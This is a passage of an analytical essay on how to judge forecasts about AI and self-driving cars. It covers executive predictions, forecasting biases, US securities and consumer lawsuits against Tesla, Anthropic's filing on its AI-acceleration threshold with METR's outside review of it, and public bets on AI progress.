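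In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that most of the tasks of people who sit at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him in full and mentions that his division runs Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools for office work. Suleyman was talking about most tasks, but the headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) changed this to "all white-collar work", a much larger claim that he shouldn't have to answer for.

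His actual statement can mean two things. If he meant that AI will be *able* to do most such tasks, the trend supports him. OpenAI's agents completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours without help in March 2026 and 35% in October, so the odds of success rose 3.6 times in seven months. At that pace, the agents would complete about 77% of such tasks by August 2027. But those are research and programming tasks at an AI company, where agents get the most practice and the most forgiving users, and failing about one task in four is still well short of "fully automated". If he meant that offices will actually be running this way, he will almost certainly be wrong, because thousands of firms would have to reorganise their work by next summer.

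**OpenAI's automated researcher.** A stretch of 1.4 would move the date to March 2029. The ratios deserve the least weight here, because there are good direct measurements of AI's research ability and OpenAI controls the work. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who have no product that depends on the outcome, think AI will probably be able to replace a company's researchers during 2027. However, the intern was an easier target, and OpenAI could declare success under the weaker of its own descriptions. It would be unwise to bet heavily for or against the date.

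In his January 2026 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would "disrupt" half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. In the same sentence he said that AI more capable than everyone "may" be only one to two years away. He was right to separate the two predictions, because employers take time to change what they do. Hinton didn't allow for that delay in 2016.

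"Disrupt" could mean that half of these jobs disappear or only that half of them change noticeably, which may happen without putting anyone out of work. Axios had reported the same range of one to five years from him in May 2025, with the stronger verb "wipe out", so the latest possible date moved eight months later in eight months. If he repeated the range every year, it would become as uninformative as "next year". His claim also depends on what millions of employers decide, and the closest precedents, Lyft's forecast for car owners and Hinton's for radiologists, both failed outright. A multiplier of 3 may therefore be too small, though neither precedent involved a technology that was improving this quickly.

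### When discounting goes wrong

Doubling or tripling the time until each predicted date would have seemed sensible for self-driving cars but not for AI in 2026. That rule would have put OpenAI's intern between August 2027 and July 2028, but OpenAI announced it in September 2026.

The base-rate rule can fail even more badly. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had gone 166 full years without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which gives a chance of 1 in 168, or 0.6%, for 2026. A forecaster who used only that figure would have ignored the most relevant fact, that AI was rapidly getting better at mathematics. Flyvbjerg concedes that forecasts from past cases may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. AI research has never been automated, so forecasters have no record of how long that takes, whereas they have a long record of delays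 to driverless taxis and tunnels.

Doubters have their own bias. In the last of Buehler's experiments, observers predicted that other people would finish a task later than those people actually did. The observers paid more attention to past delays than the people doing the task did, and overcorrected. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 were observers of this sort. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was another. He said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 got the question right the following year.

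Scepticism also tends to grow with each missed prediction, but out of proportion to the evidence. Ten misses by Musk are evidence about Musk and, to a lesser degree, about Tesla. They provide very little evidence about Waymo, which was carrying passengers without a driver while he was still promising to, and none about language models. Missed predictions should lower confidence only in the speaker who made them and the kind of claim that failed.

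How much a low probability matters depends on what someone would do about it. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of the event times the loss the precaution would prevent is greater than its cost. At 8%, the loss must be more than about twelve times the cost. A taxi driver who expects to work for another ten years can reasonably ignore Musk's forecast for 2027, since the driver would give up an income by reacting early and lose only a few months of it by reacting late. A labour ministry that gives Amodei's forecast the same 8% should probably still pay for a plan, because a plan is cheap and losing half of all entry-level office jobs would affect a great many people.

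## What holds forecasters to account: courts, regulators, outside auditors and public bets

People who bought a car or shares because of a forecast may want their money back when the predicted date passes. In the United States, a missed date alone is rarely enough to recover it. Courts consider whether a statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it, and a forecast can fail without having been either.

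### Wrong forecasts and false statements

A car maker that says its cars will drive themselves by December is making a prediction. If they don't, the prediction was wrong, but anyone suing for fraud generally has to show that the speaker didn't believe it. If the company says its cars already contain every part they need to drive themselves, and they don't, it has made a false statement of present fact. Courts disregard puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no sensible person would rely on them, such as "the best car ever made".

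Since 1995 forecasts have had extra protection. Investors used to sue when a company missed a forecast and its share price fell, and companies complained that this made it dangerous to publish forecasts at all. Congress responded with a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, as part of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers management's plans for products as well as financial projections, so a date for a robotaxi qualifies. A company escapes liability to investors if any one of these is true:

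- It labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it fail.
- The statement was too unimportant to matter to investors.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

Read literally, the first condition protects even an executive who knows the forecast is false, if the warnings are good enough. The third protects a casual social media post with no warnings, unless investors can show that its author knew the forecast was false. On an earnings call, a speaker only has to say that the forecasts may not come true and name a document that lists the risks, which is why so many calls open with a short disclaimer.

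The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can still act against a company. But the statute does not require a company to update a forecast, even when it no longer believes the date it gave.

In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it missed by a wide margin. Investors sued, but in January 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their suit, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action*. Although "on track" sounds like a statement about the present, the court treated it as part of the forecast, because anyone who announces a goal already implies that it is achievable.

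### The investors' suit against Tesla

Two Michigan retirement and benefit funds led a suit against Tesla and Elon Musk over their statements about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements fell under the safe harbour, were too general to sue over, or were not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). She considered many of Musk's claims "corporate puffery", according to Hawkins (2024) in *Tesla lawsuit autopilot dismissed elon musk self driving*.

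On 2 December 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* without relying on the safe harbour. It considered eight of Musk's statements about dates and treated at least four as plainly opinions. A sincere opinion that turns out wrong is not a false statement, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own dates.

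For the other four, the investors pointed to letters between Tesla and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from late 2020 and March 2021. The judges said these came too late to show that Musk's earlier statements had been false. They added that Tesla had told the DMV only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that the dates were impossible.

The investors also had to allege facts that made fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Musk had sold a large share of the Tesla stock available to him, but he did so after the bad news was public, and the court accepted that he may have needed cash to buy Twitter. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned also counted in its favour.

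Musk's long run of missed dates would make most listeners trust him less, but it did not help the investors much. It shows that he is bad at predicting progress in self-driving, but a plaintiff has to show that he did not believe his predictions, and someone who is wrong in the same direction every year may well believe them.

A company loses the safe harbour for three years if a court or agency has ordered it to obey the antifraud laws. The judges did not decide whether Tesla's earlier settlement with the SEC triggered this rule, because they did not need to. Their ruling is not binding precedent. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they had refused to rehear the case by early January 2026.

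A newer suit, in Texas, covers people who bought shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day Tesla's Austin service opened. According to CFO Dive, the complaint accuses Tesla, Musk and two finance chiefs of concealing how risky the technology was. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss this suit too, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe (2026), *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

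GM also defeated an investor lawsuit over Cruise. In February 2026 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed the last claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The investors had mostly alleged that Cruise's cars were less advanced and less safe than GM said. Such claims about the present are easier to check than forecasts, but investors can still lose when they sue over them.

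### The buyers' suit

Tesla's customers began suing in September 2022. In its motion to dismiss, Tesla argued that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a 'failure' — but not fraud* (2022) reported. Its lawyers added that regular software updates showed the company was really working towards the goal, according to Teslarati.

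Tesla is right about the law, but its lawyers' phrase poorly describes what the company told buyers. Musk did call the coast-to-coast drive a goal, but it was due within about fourteen months, which is not long-term. At the October 2016 press conference where he announced it, he also made a claim about cars that already existed, saying that all cars leaving the factory "have hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy".

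In May 2024 the court let the buyers pursue fraud and negligence claims over both statements despite this argument, but threw out their warranty claims. The remaining plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, had paid $8,000 for two driver-assistance packages in early 2017. Few people would fight a company like Tesla for years over $8,000, so in practice such claims depend largely on whether buyers can sue together as a class.

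In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let them do so, but only over the hardware claim. She noted in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Tesla sells its cars directly and doesn't run conventional advertisements. Almost anyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software would therefore have read about it on Tesla's website, where the hardware claim appeared from October 2016 to August 2024.

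The claim about the cross-country drive failed this test and could not support a class action, because nobody could show that most buyers had seen it. Musk had repeated it on Twitter, where his account has over 200 million followers, but one post from 2017 drew only about 300 engagements and another from 2019 about 2,000.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the hardware classes too. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). They did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case is still pending. The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to let them proceed as a class (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

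If the hardware claim ever reaches a jury, Tesla could reasonably argue that it was partly a forecast, because nobody in 2016 knew how much computing power unsupervised driving would need. But Tesla wrote as a matter of fact, not belief, that the cars had the hardware they needed. In January 2025, Musk conceded that owners who had bought FSD would need a new computer, and added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

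Tesla's marketing suggested that the software was waiting for testing and regulatory approval, an explanation the company has often given for delays. According to Lin's order, the buyers also presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California, which it would have to do before regulators could approve one.

### California's case over the product names

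The DMV has done better against Tesla than the investors or the buyers have, probably because it complained about names and descriptions instead of dates. It objected to "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence on Tesla's website describing trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published that sentence, and the DMV did not have to show what Musk believed about the future or which buyers had read which page.

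Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had not objected. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

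The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the sales licence either. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

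Tesla still disputes the finding. That month it asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath (2026), *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No ruling has been reported.

The case didn't stop Tesla's sales for even a day, but it changed what the company tells customers, which neither class action has done. It didn't restrict Musk's dated predictions, so he can still say that Teslas will drive themselves everywhere next year, as long as Tesla doesn't advertise them as if they already do.

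### Anthropic's forecast in a share offering

The statutory safe harbour doesn't protect forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which a company going public usually doesn't yet do. Lyft was going public in March 2019, which may explain why its prospectus described as a goal what John Zimmer had said "will" happen.

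Investors who sue over an offering document also have an easier task than those who sued Musk. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, because the law imposes strict liability for untrue statements and omissions of important facts, according to Justia's *U.S. 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. But they must show that their own shares came from that offering, which can be difficult once other shares are trading.

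Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company either observes such an acceleration or expects one. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Investors could easily read this unusual forecast as a boast, although it is a warning to a safety team.

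Anthropic could not use the safe harbour if the acceleration failed to appear, but it probably wouldn't need to. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case also about an offering document, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. The Court also held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

The part of the sentence about current models is therefore more open to legal challenge, because it describes the present. A divided Ninth Circuit panel recently relied on a similar distinction when it revived a suit over the broker Robinhood's public offering. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Court Revives Investor Suit Over Post-IPO Selloff* quotes one judge's view that Robinhood could have disclosed its weakening results without having "speculated about the future". If Anthropic's records showed that current models had already crossed the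 threshold, or that there was little reason to expect future models to cross it, an investor would have a stronger complaint than one about a missed forecast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Five days before that filing, METR had published its own finding from those records, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the filing. The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide, so Anthropic could reasonably think that nothing it had observed had crossed the threshold yet. Still, someone who read only the filing would probably have guessed that less had already happened.

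METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it understated the acceleration. Dario Amodei had made the opposite mistake about code by claiming too much. A company can gain from either error, because fast progress attracts customers and investors, but reporting it in a risk report means admitting that stricter safeguards may be due. These incentives are a good reason to have someone outside the company measure its progress, though they don't show that Anthropic understated anything on purpose.

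Outsiders can't check METR's work, though, because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether that justifies each redaction. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the documents without publishing anything sensitive.

Even so, this is better evidence than OpenAI's grade for its own research intern, because METR neither set the target nor gains if Anthropic meets it. An auditor can also examine records within weeks, whereas the judges in the Tesla litigation were considering statements up to six years old. METR could measure how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026, but no auditor could confirm then that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027.

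### Gary Marcus's bets

A bet settles a forecast without a court or an auditor if both sides agree on the test beforehand. Gary Marcus has twice tried to get Musk to bet. In May 2022, after Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and proposed five tests, including whether an AI could follow a film and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Other people raised the stake to $500,000. In April 2024, when Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that he was wrong, and the businessman Damion Hankejh raised that to $10 million.

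Musk took neither bet. He would almost certainly have lost the second, though a million dollars means little to him. By not replying, he avoided having to define "smarter than any one human".

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a version of the challenge in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

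The stakes say something about how confident each man was. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worth making only if he thinks his chance of winning is above

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Marcus needs only to think the chance is below 91%. So if both were betting to win and not just to make a point, Brundage must hold a very strong opinion and Marcus only a mild one.

Seven of the tasks are demanding but fairly ordinary. AI has to understand new films, understand new novels, write short biographies without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without made-up cases, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make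 scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to do at least one of those three.

The bet has more than a year left. AI has probably passed the test on proofs, because several of its mathematical results in autumn 2026 came with computer-checked versions. The Riemann hypothesis may help Brundage with the Nobel task, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a mathematician guided Claude at the start, so the judges could reasonably decide either way. The literary tasks will be even harder to judge because they are a matter of taste.

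A bet may also lead a forecaster with money or pride at stake to deliver whatever satisfies its wording, whether or not the product is ready. Musk, for example, hurried to sell the first Cybercabs partly to win a bet.

### Forecasts for the next few months

In his post for Redwood Research about Amodei's prediction, Greenblatt proposes that AI companies publish forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months, with clear tests, about things that matter more than the share of code AI writes. They could do this without a lawsuit or an opponent. Anthropic, for example, could forecast which kinds of software engineering AI will be able to do alone and how much AI will speed up the company's engineers.

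He would also like such figures to appear in official documents like system cards, the reports companies publish with new models. He generally believes Anthropic's precise claims in such documents because more people check them, but he no longer puts much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks about the same subjects.

If a company published forecasts often, people could judge it on a series of results, which they can't do with a single claim about AGI. Suppose it publishes twenty independent forecasts in a year and gives each a 70% chance. Ten or fewer will come true about 5% of the time if 70% is accurate, and about 87% of the time if the true chance is 40%. One year would usually be enough to tell which is the case. Real forecasts about AI are not independent, because one surprise can make several of them wrong, so in practice it would take somewhat longer.

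Greenblatt promises to go out of his way to praise executives who make good short-term predictions, because he worries that criticism alone will silence them. Some evidence supports this worry. Lyft used weaker language in the document that investors could sue over, and Amodei's latest essay on powerful AI gives no date that can be missed. Publishing twenty forecasts will also give a company's critics several failures to point to, which the company could avoid by publishing none.

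Silence from forecasters seems a smaller danger than forecasts that nobody can grade. Congress also worried in 1995 that executives would stop making forecasts, but they have kept making them. Musk has named a new date for self-driving nearly every year, and no court in these cases has held him liable for missing one. This legal safety has not made his forecasts more accurate. Companies also promise early dates to raise their share price, recruit staff and win customers, and a few critical blog posts won't outweigh those incentives.

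The worry does matter when deciding what to punish. Greenblatt minded the missed prediction about code less than Amodei's calling it "absolutely true" afterwards. If critics are mild about honest misses and severe only about false accounts of the present or refusals to concede, executives have little reason to stop forecasting. Fear of lawsuits is not much of a reason either, because once a company is listed, the safe harbour covers the kind of forecasts Greenblatt wants, as long as the company labels them as forecasts and explains what could make them fail.
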